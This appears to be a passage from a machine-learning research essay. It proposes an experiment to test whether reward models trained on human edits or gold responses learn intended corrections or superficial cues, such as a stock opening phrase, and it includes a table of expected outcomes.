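The harm is probably greatest when one writer's habits appear in every pair, as in the "Stronger Preferred" data. If hundreds of people write the gold responses, one person's fondness for lists appears in only a few pairs, while correct facts appear in most. But using many writers doesn't remove the ways they all differ from the drafts. If the drafts always open with "Great question!" and people never do, that phrase predicts the label perfectly, however many people write the responses.

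Tie pairs could help with gold responses as well as edits. Crome's ties need only two answers and an unrelated question, so a developer could use a gold response and the draft it replaces as the two answers.

### An experiment on outputs

Evidence from classifiers can't show how often each problem occurs when people correct a model's responses. An experiment could separate the problems by controlling what editors correct and what else they change.

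The researchers would collect a model's own answers that contain one of four faults: a wrong unit, a wrong name, a missing condition or a reversed comparison. Editors would correct only wrong units and names for half of the training groups, and all four faults for the other half. Every group would have the same number of pairs.

The groups would also differ in which answers contained a harmless phrase, such as "To be precise" at the start. In some groups, every corrected answer would contain the phrase and no draft would. In others, a separate coin toss would decide whether each answer contained it. Further groups would train on independent gold responses to the same questions, with one writer supplying the responses for some groups and many writers for others.

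After training, the researchers would compare the model's preferences on new pairs. The table shows what they should find if the model had learned only the intended distinction or only a superficial cue.

| Test pair | Intended distinction | Superficial cue | Gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong unit and its correction, neither with the phrase | Prefers the correction | No preference gained | Prefers the correction |
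| The same correct answer with and without the phrase | No preference | Prefers the phrase | No preference |
| A missing condition and its correction, neither with the phrase | Prefers the correction | No preference gained | No preference gained |
| A wrong unit with the phrase and its correction without it | Prefers the correction | Prefers the wrong unit | Prefers the correction |

The missing condition would be a new kind of fault only for the groups whose editors never corrected a missing condition. The baseline is how strongly the model preferred to include the condition before training. If that preference is unchanged after training, the edits merely failed to teach the model to include the condition. If it is weaker, the edits did the kind of damage that Joshi and He found in classifiers.

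The researchers should also have the model write new answers and count how often the faults and the added phrase appear in them, because a model can rank two responses correctly and still not write the better one. They should count with a program that compares the answers with the correct ones, since a language model acting as judge might miss the corrections.

Researchers don't know real editors' habits in advance, so a version with natural edits would need another control. HelpSteer3 provides one because it includes both good and bad edits of the same responses. If a reward model trained only on good edits and their originals also scores the bad edits above the originals, it has probably learned to reward signs of editing.
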